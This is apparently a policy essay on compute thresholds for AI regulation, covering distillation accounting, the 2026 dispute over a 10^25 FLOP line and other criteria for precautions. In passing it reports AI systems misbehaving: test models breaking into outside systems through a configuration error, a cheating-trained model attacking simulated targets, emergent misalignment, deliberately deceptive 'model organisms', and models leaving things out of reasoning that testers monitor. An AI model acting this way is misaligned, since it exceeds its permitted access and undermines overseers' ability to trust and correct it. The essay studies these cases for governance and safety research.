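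The limited ability of models that fit on such hardware also limits how dangerous a worm could be as a step towards loss of control. A hundred thousand slow copies of a weak model can try to break into many more machines than one copy can, but together they still can't match a frontier model's ability. However, the models that fit on this hardware are improving. A worm carrying a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would be a much more serious problem than anything in these experiments. If past lags hold, such a model could fit on one graphics card by the spring of 2028, though the worm would still need machines with enough memory to run it.

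A shortage of compute protects people least in biology, because the design tools are already small and a single success could be enough for a catastrophe. The difficulty of the laboratory work does protect people, but the important uncertainty is how much of that difficulty a language model can remove. If most of it lies in practical skill that people learn only in a laboratory, even a very good model running at home would help a beginner little. But if a patient adviser can talk a beginner through the work, the danger begins when a model that good can run on a computer nobody is monitoring.

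## Is training compute a good line between ordinary and precautionary work?

Training compute is a good way to choose which large general-purpose models to examine first, but it doesn't reliably identify the dangerous ones. Smaller models may also be dangerous, as small biological design tools already suggest. Heim and Koessler, who make the most careful case for compute thresholds, accept all of this. So much of the argument about where to put a threshold is really about what should happen to a project that crosses it.

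### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulators' attention. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so ordinary mistakes do more harm.

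Direct tests of a model's abilities track risk better than training compute does, but they can't be run until the model exists. A developer can work out a training run's compute from the parameters and tokens it plans to use, and can tell a regulator before the run starts. One of the models that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's 2026 tests was an unreleased research model, so a rule that took effect only at release would have come too late for it.

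Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. An Nvidia H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 of them for three months. A company that rents out chips can tell from its billing records that a customer has used that many, without looking at the customer's data or code. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centre, as xAI does. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is highly uncertain, which suggests that outsiders can make only a rough estimate without access to a company's records.

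Compute thresholds are harder to evade than they may seem. The obvious way is to use less compute, but with a given method that produces a weaker, less worrying model. A developer could also lie, though *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then deceiving the government about it. That is plausible for the largest runs but less so for runs near a threshold of 10^25. At the rental prices quoted in Air and colleagues' study of self-replication, a run of that size on H100s now costs about $17 million to $28 million, excluding experiments and failed attempts.

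Because compute costs money, a high threshold also tends to apply to companies that can afford to comply. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead of how much computation went into it. The newsletter answered that somebody would then have to run expensive tests on every new model, that start-ups couldn't pay for them, and that most of the tests would examine models with no realistic chance of being dangerous.

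Given these advantages, Heim and Koessler conclude that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. While nobody knows what a model can do, however, they would let a regulator require precautions based on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

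### Does more compute mean more risk?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that a fixed compute threshold will soon single out the wrong models, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

Cases that fit her argument are easy to find. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B came out seven months later, used about a fifth as much training compute and did better on many tests. Any compute threshold between the two would have exempted Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, while covering Falcon 180B.

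Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real difficulties but misdescribes what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. If compute is only used to pick out models for closer study, it can rank many models wrongly and still be useful. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have correctly separated GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25, from Falcon and Llama 3 8B, which were both much less capable. Compute is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable when they are within a factor of ten of each other, especially if they come from different years, but a much better one when the gap is a factor of a thousand.

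Some of the leading models now differ by a factor of ten in training compute, such as GPT-6 Astra and most of the Claude models of 2026. A threshold that covers every frontier model therefore has to be far below the largest training run, and it will also cover some models that nobody would call frontier.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which a group of experts wrote after Newsom's veto, takes a position between Hooker's and that of Heim and Koessler. It treats compute as a useful measure but rejects it as the sole criterion, and recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes.

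### Counting the teacher

Distillation makes it unclear which compute to count. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, separates the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's production of outputs for the student. Current policies typically count only the student's training. Large companies use distillation too. Meta made the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

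Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^26 FLOP. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP.

The compute needed to produce the teacher's outputs depends on the method. If the teacher writes 100 billion tokens of the student's training text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it uses 10^23 FLOP. The student can learn more from each token if it is trained on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, instead of only on the token the teacher produced. Supplying these probabilities for all 17 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times as much as the student's own training.

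| What the regulator counts | Teacher writes 100 billion tokens | Teacher scores all 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| All of that and the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Depending on how the teacher's compute is counted, the same student model can therefore be at a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP line, almost twice the line or more than ten times the line. None of these ways of counting is satisfactory. If regulators ignore the teacher, a developer can train a very large model, keep it private and sell a strong student model with a small compute count. If they count all of the teacher's training, small projects get absurdly large totals. A university student who fine-tuned a small model on a thousand answers from GPT-6 Astra would have a project counted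 at nearly 10^27 FLOP, and couldn't know this unless OpenAI published the figure.

It is a reasonable compromise to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train the teacher. The EU AI Act does this for synthetic data (training text written by a model), while the revoked US executive order did not. The compromise hardly changes the total in the first column, even though 100 billion tokens from a good teacher could improve the student a great deal. Even for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI gives as an extreme case, producing the synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute.

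A good defense of thresholds is that the teacher in this example is itself over the line, so its developer should already have had to test it. A student rarely gets far beyond its teacher. Distillation therefore does little harm to a threshold meant to find new dangers when they first appear, but it is a serious problem for one meant to cover everyone who has a dangerous ability. The student can pick up the ability without the teacher's safeguards, and its developer may have no obligations to the regulator. The defense also assumes that the teacher's developer is in a place where the law applies.

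### Some operations count for more than others

Total training compute counts every operation equally. That mattered less when pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the compute, as Epoch AI says it did when the EU AI Act was being drafted. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length.

Extra training after pretraining can produce large gains for the compute involved. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scored 77. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. These are guesses, since OpenAI hasn't confirmed that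 o1 was built on GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because o1-high spends more computation on each answer.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students, rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

Heim and Koessler recommended leaving all post-training out of the count because scaling laws describe pretraining, post-training was then a small part of the total, and many different people fine-tune the same model, so measuring it again each time would be impractical. The argument about fine-tuning by other people still holds, but post-training is no longer small. A regulator who followed their advice today could leave out a large part of what makes a reasoning model capable. Counting post-training is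 better, though a plain sum still gives an operation of reasoning training no more weight than one of pretraining.

The total also omits the compute developers use to train separate reward models. These judge the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the quality of their judgements affects what the main model learns. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tasks, tools and marking schemes, and the counting rules don't neatly cover that compute either.

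Inference is a harder case, because the user decides how much to use after training. A model that can search the web, run code and work for hours is more capable than the same model answering in one go, with the same training compute. The newsletter Transformer suggests that regulators could count inference too, but adding it to the training total wouldn't help much. With UK AISI's allowance of 100 million tokens, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^19 FLOP on one attempt at a simulated network attack. That is two millionths of 10^25 FLOP. A thousand attempts would add only 0.2 per cent, although they might turn failure into success.

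The better remedy is to test models with the tools and time that a determined user would give them. This fits the role Heim and Koessler want for compute, which is to filter which models get tested. But the tests would miss a model that is too small to pass the filter and that good tools have made dangerous. The worm that Guan and colleagues built around a one-chip model was an early case.

Epoch AI still sees a use for compute as a measure despite these problems. It expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute, and suggests adding better measurement and more testing. It also suggests regulating companies or particular uses of AI, which would shift attention away from counting operations altogether.

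### Other kinds of model and other kinds of harm

Scaling laws relate training compute to performance among similar models. A language model trained with 10^22 FLOP is unimpressive by today's standards, but about the same amount of compute was enough to make Evo useful for designing viruses. The 2023 US executive order set a separate, lower threshold for biology, yet Evo's first version still fell below it by a factor of nearly eight. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover a good deal of harmless work on proteins and genes.

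Heim and Koessler limit their case to general-purpose models and leave dangerous specialised models partly to other regulation. They thereby acknowledge the limits of training compute as a measure, but their scheme leaves out what may be the most worrying use of small computers.

Compute is also nearly irrelevant to harm that comes from where an institution uses a model. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, as part of a system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Training such a model takes very little computation. The model was dangerous because officials used it in decisions about people who had little chance to object. A compute threshold would have covered it only if set low enough to include practically every computer in the country.

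Supporters of thresholds don't dispute this. Heim and Koessler think most requirements on AI shouldn't depend on training compute, and the newsletter Transformer says that thresholds are poorly suited to racial bias and fake sexual images. A compute threshold can coexist with rules on lending, policing or medicine. But a legislature that has passed a threshold may feel that it has dealt with AI.

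### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who relies on a threshold can miss dangerous work below it or burden harmless work above it. Moving the line down reduces the number of misses and increases the number of false alarms. It is worth doing when

extra dangerous models found × benefit of finding one > extra harmless models tested × cost of testing one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 brings in 41 more models, one of them dangerous. Testing costs $2 million a model and has an even chance of preventing $1 billion of damage from the dangerous one. The expected benefit is $500 million and testing the other 40 costs $80 million, so the lower line is well worth having. If lowering it again, to 10^23, adds another 1,000 harmless models, testing them costs $2 billion, and the change is worthwhile only if it also brings in more than four dangerous models.

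The consequences of crossing the line matter as much as its position. If crossing it meant a year's delay that cost each developer $100 million, instead of a $2 million test, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would cost $4 billion and wouldn't be worth it on these figures. A line that is sensible for testing can therefore be too low for a ban. This is the best argument for using compute only as a filter to decide which models to test, since false alarms would then cost little and the line could be lower.

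With actual models, the choice looks roughly like this:

| Line (FLOP) | Models it covers | Models it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | nearly every serious language model, including Llama 3 8B | Evo's first version |
| 10^25 | GPT-4, Grok 4, GPT-6 Astra | probably Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight model of early 2026 |
| 10^26 | GPT-6 Astra, probably Grok 4 | most of the Claude models released in 2026 |
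| 10^27 | probably nothing on sale | everything else |

Lowering the line trades more false alarms for fewer misses only if dangerous work tends to need more compute than harmless work. Puri compared harmful campaigns with common academic and business jobs and found that fraud and propaganda tend to need less. He measured the compute needed to run models, not to train them, but the same reasoning applies to training. For harms like these, lowering the line flags harmless work long before it catches any additional dangerous work.

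### Should the line rise or fall?

Any compute threshold a legislature sets will eventually become wrong. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in comments on a draft of the California report that officials may learn that models above a threshold don't merit special attention, or that better methods may bring dangerous abilities to models below it. Both could happen at once. The group added that provisions for updating tend to drop out of bills unless someone pushes for them, and that the final draft of SB 1047 had almost none.

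Heim and Koessler find that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the compute line. One reason to lower it is that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. One reason to raise it is that more small organisations will cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper. Another is that the models just above the line may prove fairly harmless. The answer also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society has prepared for them.

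Some of the disagreement goes away once the purpose of the line is clear. A regulator who wants to see each new ability when it first appears should raise the line as frontier training runs grow, while one who wants to cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability should lower it as the compute required for that ability falls. A single number can't serve both purposes for long. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year and the required compute falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's rough guess, a line that starts at 10^26 would have to move to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years for the first purpose and to 10^24 for the second.

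The newsletter Transformer proposes a rising threshold. Regulators would test each new wave of models and, if they found nothing dangerous, raise the threshold to just above the compute used to train that wave. This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget as long as the tests find nothing dangerous. Once a wave proves dangerous, as the hacking tests of 2026 suggest has begun to happen, raising the threshold would exempt later models with the same abilities from scrutiny.

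### The dispute over 10^25

These questions became a political fight in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a scheme in which independent evaluators would examine frontier models and the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block dangerous ones.

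David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the bill's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had repeated his call for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks argued that the threshold would reach developers of much less capable systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The article estimates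 that the leading models are trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold.

Anthropic proposes combining a compute threshold with a financial one. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both conditions. The company says the bill puts the framework into legislative form. The framework also recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

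Sacks is right about the compute test on its own. A well-funded start-up can already afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and if chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the cost will fall from $17 million to $28 million now to about $4 million to $7 million by the end of 2030. The financial test answers most of this objection, since a company with half a billion dollars of AI revenue is hardly a start-up. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, counts only five companies that currently meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That may be slightly too few, as Amazon and Microsoft also build large models and have plenty of money, but even with those two added, the conditions would cover far less than most of Silicon Valley.

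The comparison with 10^27 is also misleading because it treats the largest known run as the frontier. According to Anthropic's own figures, which came out a few days after Sacks spoke, some frontier models needed less than a tenth of that compute. For those models, the proposed line is less than ten times too low, if it's too low at all. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt more small companies, but also most of the recent models from the company that wrote the bill.

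Both sides have money at stake. Sacks invests in start-ups, and Anthropic already does much of the testing and reporting that the framework would require. Huxiu argues that the rules would therefore cost least for companies already at the frontier and make it expensive for others to join them later. These financial interests don't make either side's argument wrong, and any rule that requires serious testing would probably make entry expensive for newcomers.

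Safety advocates, by contrast, have attacked the bill as too weak, mostly for reasons other than compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that it makes dangerous models very hard to block and overrides state laws. He also calls it rigid, because it gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A compute line that only Congress could change would have the same defect. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since accepted that parts of the draft could be improved (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

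The wording of the proposed line is a weakness that has had less attention than the line's distance from the frontier. The framework applies to companies that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 training FLOP, but it's unclear whether that includes a company that fine-tunes somebody else's large model. If it does, many firms that have never done a big training run would meet the compute test, and Sacks would have a stronger point about those that also meet the financial test.

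The other is that the financial test produces fewer false alarms but more misses. At current rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million to $280 million. A new company with rich backers could pay for one and many experiments, and still spend less than $1 billion in the year. If it had no products to sell yet, it would meet neither financial test, and the obligations wouldn't apply to it however capable its model was.

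## Which other features of a project should call for precautions?

Six features besides training compute can show that a project needs care: a dangerous ability found in testing, novelty, freedom to act in the outside world, hazardous training data, irreversible steps, and a research aim that would make powerful systems easier for others to build. Heim and Koessler themselves want regulators to complement compute thresholds with other measures. Each feature catches some projects that a compute threshold misses, but none works well alone. The research aim is the hardest to apply, because an idea that makes large models much cheaper to train can come from somebody with a laptop.

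### Tested abilities

Testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and record how often it succeeds. Success is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Short benchmarks can miss what a model does with long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Testers also often read a model's written reasoning, but future models may learn to leave things out of it.

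Tests also come too late to tell a researcher whether to start a project.

### Novelty

A system unlike any studied before may behave in ways that nobody has thought to test. Novelty can't be measured in units, so someone has to compare the project with the most similar well-studied system and judge whether the differences matter. The developer usually knows the most about those differences but has an incentive to downplay them.

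Even an honest reviewer who looks for novelty can miss a project that needs precautions. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's group found it by accident. Fine-tuning a well-known model on a few thousand examples is very routine in machine learning, so a reviewer looking for novelty would probably have approved the project without hesitation.

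Li and colleagues argue that the effect is predictable. Before fine-tuning, they ran test questions through the original model and measured how far its internal activity on each question was from its average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful answers to the questions closest to the training examples. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. A developer with access to the model's internals could use this measure to decide which questions to test first. However, the harmfulness scores came from another AI model, whose ratings agreed only moderately with a person's.

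### Freedom to act

A model that can only return text to one person needs that person's help to do harm. A model has more freedom if it can use tools, the internet, passwords or money, run unchecked for a long time, or copy itself. A researcher can list most of these permissions before a project starts, whatever the size of the model.

A list of permissions can be wrong. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error allowed it. Testing whether the internet can be reached from inside the test environment is safer than trusting the settings.

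This criterion also flags a lot of harmless work, because programmers routinely let coding agents search the web and install software. And a developer who publishes a model without tools can't know which tools its users will add.

### Hazardous data

A model is unlikely to become good at designing viruses without data about viruses, and a researcher can inspect a dataset before training starts. In biology, the researcher could compare each genetic sequence with a list of dangerous pathogens and their close relatives. It's hard to decide how long the list should be, because people who develop vaccines need much of the same data. Excluding data also gives limited protection once a model is public, because somebody else can fine-tune an open-weight model such as Evo on the viruses that its developers left out.

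Outside biology, inspection can miss the problem entirely. Qureshi, in notes to a podcast about the work of the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes an experiment in which a model that preferred a certain animal generated lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up some of the preference, although the numbers looked ordinary. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Distillation might pass unwanted traits from a large model to a small one in the same way, even if the developer removed every visibly bad answer.

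### Steps that nobody can undo

Releasing a model's parameters should call for precautions, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. This criterion is the easiest to apply, since a release is a definite event and the developer can still stop just before it. Theft has the same effect but gives the developer no such chance to stop, so a model that would be dangerous in public needs good security from the moment it exists.

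By itself, the criterion covers far too much. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and very few of them are dangerous. It helps to compare a release with what people can already download. A version of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to write better Welsh gives a criminal nothing that the original didn't. But this comparison can miss a large change that builds up over a long series of releases, each adding little to the one before.

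Releasing parameters isn't the only permanent step. An agent can delete a stranger's records, and a researcher can publish a method.

### Small models that researchers train to misbehave

Some safety researchers create misaligned models on purpose. They call them "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), a research plan from Anthropic, argued that researchers had no strong evidence of AI systems deceiving the people who train them, so they could not study what causes such deception or which techniques remove it.

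In one proposed experiment, the model has instructions to tell users that it hates them, while its training rewards helpful and harmless answers. Each conversation has a label showing whether the model is in training or in use. After training, the researchers change the label to "in use" and see whether the hostile behaviour appears.

Emergent misalignment suits this kind of research because it occurs in very small models. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including law and car maintenance, also produced it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

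*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) studies three copies of an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on roughly 6,000 examples of one kind of bad advice. If an example averages 300 tokens, the usual formula gives about 3 × 10^16 FLOP per copy, or about an hour on a good laptop. On questions outside their training subject, the copies gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

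Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the cause among the model's 576 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. On nine test questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 51 to 13 per cent for the copy trained on financial advice, and from 39 to 23 per cent for the medical one. The answers remained as coherent as before. Few people could afford such detailed work on a frontier model, and even fewer have access to its parameters.

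Researchers usually judge such work to be low-risk, and for models of this size they are right. The models are weak and have no tools, and their owners can delete them. The models don't seem to help with deliberate misuse either. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model and saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The model mostly gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

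The findings are less solid than one might expect from the number of papers. Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of good financial advice corrected their model's misalignment, and that the model then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to computer code, and the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average. When they took an internal correction from a model trained on insecure code and applied it to one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

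If results depend this much on details, researchers have good reason to repeat the experiments on more capable models, and the risk rises when they do. The variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained in environments that encouraged cheating attacked only simulated targets. With live internet access, the same experiment could have harmed real people.

Hubinger and colleagues also planned separate studies of a bad goal, deception and awareness of being tested before combining them in one demonstration. A critic has compared research on deliberately misaligned models to testing atomic bombs as preparation for nuclear proliferation. The comparison is absurd for a model with 3 billion parameters but much less so for a laboratory's most capable model.

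Publishing a misaligned model adds a smaller risk. Li and colleagues have put theirs online, including some with 32 billion parameters. Anyone with the public datasets and a rented server could make similar ones, so the release does little to help a malicious person. But somebody might use such a model to generate training data without knowing it was misaligned.

### An idea from a laptop

Suppose a student finds a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual compute. The student's model is weak, has no tools and was trained on ordinary text, so nothing about it looks dangerous. But if the method works at every scale, a company that uses 10^27 FLOP gets a model that would otherwise have needed 10^28. Ho's best guess is that progress is tenfold a year, so the student would have brought future models forward by about a year.

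The large companies would probably hear about it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, they copy ideas from groups with little compute, still follow the academic literature and hire many people from universities.

Nobody has a good way to recognise such an idea in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation, so asking about the aim of the research might well not have revealed how important the Transformer was. A better measure is how many times more compute the old method needs than the new one to reach the same performance. But a student can measure this only in small runs, and many ideas that look good in small runs disappoint in larger ones.

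Because important ideas are so rare, even accurate reviewers would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one paper in 10,000 contains a real tenfold saving. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of such papers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, they will flag about 110 harmless papers for each important one they catch.

Nuclear physics has a similar problem. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Since the 1970s, researchers have explored ways to do this with lasers tuned to affect only one isotope. The best methods known seem to cost about as much as gas centrifuges, but nobody has proved that a very cheap one is impossible, and physicists can legally develop and publish lasers and techniques that might lead to one. Governments mostly intervene near the end of that path. The details of SILEX,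 an Australian company's laser enrichment process, are secret, and the authorities would probably investigate anyone who set out to enrich uranium by the kilogram.

A government could treat AI in the same way, leaving general research on learning alone and stepping in only when somebody had a method that made large training runs much cheaper. Unfortunately, the last stage is much shorter in AI. An enrichment plant takes years to build and needs uranium, which inspectors can track even if enrichment becomes cheap. A training method may be a few pages of code that any company with a data centre could try within days. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. They would still limit who could use a tenfold saving, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs a data centre, but they would offer little protection if the saving were 300,000-fold.

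Far more people want to make AI training cheaper than want to enrich uranium at home. Some supporters of strict controls think this matters little, because serious progress needs industrial-scale experiments, which governments could restrict without restricting individuals. Whether they are right depends on what remains to be discovered. If Byrnes is right that there is a fairly simple and far more efficient learning method, somebody might find it mostly by thinking, and a government could prevent that only by restricting what individuals write and publish.

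Automating AI research could have an effect similar to that of a cheaper training method, because it makes research labour cheaper. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems. This measure covers a whole company and is hard to apply to one project. A reviewer could instead ask whether a system can take a research question to a tested answer without help, but ordinary coding agents already do part of that work.

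### Capabilities research and other research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving AI companies' compute away from research that makes models more capable, so it has to define which research does that. It classifies compute use as "capabilities" if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when the work also improves safety. The central cases are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Research counts as "non-capabilities" only if its effect on capabilities is minimal. AI systems and people would work together to classify each job.

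Some safety research falls on the capabilities side of this line. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the technique then made ChatGPT far more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use exempt compute to make large capability gains. On the AI Futures Project's blog, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing AI would mean in practice.

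In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a companion definition. They would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. They still prefer their definition to one that counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because the narrower definition leaves companies compute for safety research and lets outsiders keep using the models, which spreads power and information.

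Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but it deliberately leaves out the student's idea. Dean and Larsen's system of checks would probably miss it too, even if the work were done inside a company. They suggest that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute each one used. A wrongly exempted experiment that used a millionth of the exempt compute would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of being chosen.

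Both definitions are for AI companies. If a government applied "any positive effect" to universities, that standard would cover most of machine learning, and researchers would object strongly. Open publication lets other people find mistakes. For example, Rao and colleagues could test claims about emergent misalignment because earlier researchers had published their data and methods. Secrecy also tends to help the largest laboratories, because a student who can't publish a method can still take it to a company that offers a job.

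Another objection concerns academic freedom. A reviewer who could stop research because of where it might lead would have power over nearly everybody in the field, with very little evidence to guide decisions. The US government accepted a version of this argument in 1985, when President Reagan signed a directive that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Agencies were to use formal classification where national security required control.

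These are good reasons not to make researchers ask permission before they start small-scale work. They are weaker reasons not to ask someone who has already found a large, repeatable saving to tell others before publishing it. But it isn't obvious whom to tell, because the people best able to check the result at scale work for companies that would profit from it.

### Six projects

*Beyond Compute* (2025) proposes combining several criteria in a weighted framework. With a weighted sum, a project that is harmless in five respects can get a low total even if the sixth could lead to a pandemic. A sum also ignores how criteria interact. Internet access, for example, matters much more for a capable model than for a weak one. The table therefore keeps the criteria separate.

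| Project | Dangerous ability | Novelty | Freedom to act | Hazardous data | Permanent step | Makes AI easier to build | When to take extra care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's language model | no | no | no | no | no | no | no special need |
| A fine-tuned open-weight model | depends on the original | rarely | no | sometimes | if published | rarely | when choosing data and before release |
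| A small agent with live internet access | limited | rarely | yes | no | some of its actions | no | before connecting it |
| A model trained on virus sequences | possible | possible | no | yes | if published | possible, for biology | before training |
| A training method that saves 90% of compute | none by itself | yes | no | no | once published | yes | before publication |
| A 10^27 FLOP run | likely | yes | usually | probably some | if released or stolen | yes | before training and throughout |

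The fine-tuned model is the hardest to judge from its description. Most fine-tuning changes a model's style or teaches it a narrow subject, but fine-tuning can also remove safeguards or teach a model to attack computer networks. The agent's permissions matter more than its size. A weak agent that can send email from a hospital's account can do more damage than a stronger one that can only read web pages.

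Of the small projects, the virus model needs the most care before training starts, though how much depends on which viruses it learns from. A model trained only on viruses that infect bacteria is much closer to ordinary research than one trained on viruses that infect humans. For the training method, the first question is whether the saving persists in larger runs. If it disappears at 10^21 FLOP, the student's paper is still interesting, but the method gives no special reason for caution.

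Some projects belong in two rows. A person could fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model to make money by any means, then give it a payment card and a rented server. A reviewer who looked only at the fine-tuning or only at the agent would miss much of the danger.

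## What duties do laws and treaty proposals attach to compute levels?

Several laws in Europe and the United States base duties on training compute, but none now requires anything of someone who trains, fine-tunes or runs a model on a laptop. Universities have almost no duties either, though an ambitious one could reach the lowest European threshold. The laws in force require large developers to test, document and report. Treaty proposals would go much further and ban the largest training runs. The most detailed proposal would also restrict what a researcher with a laptop could study and publish.

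### Two levels in the European Union

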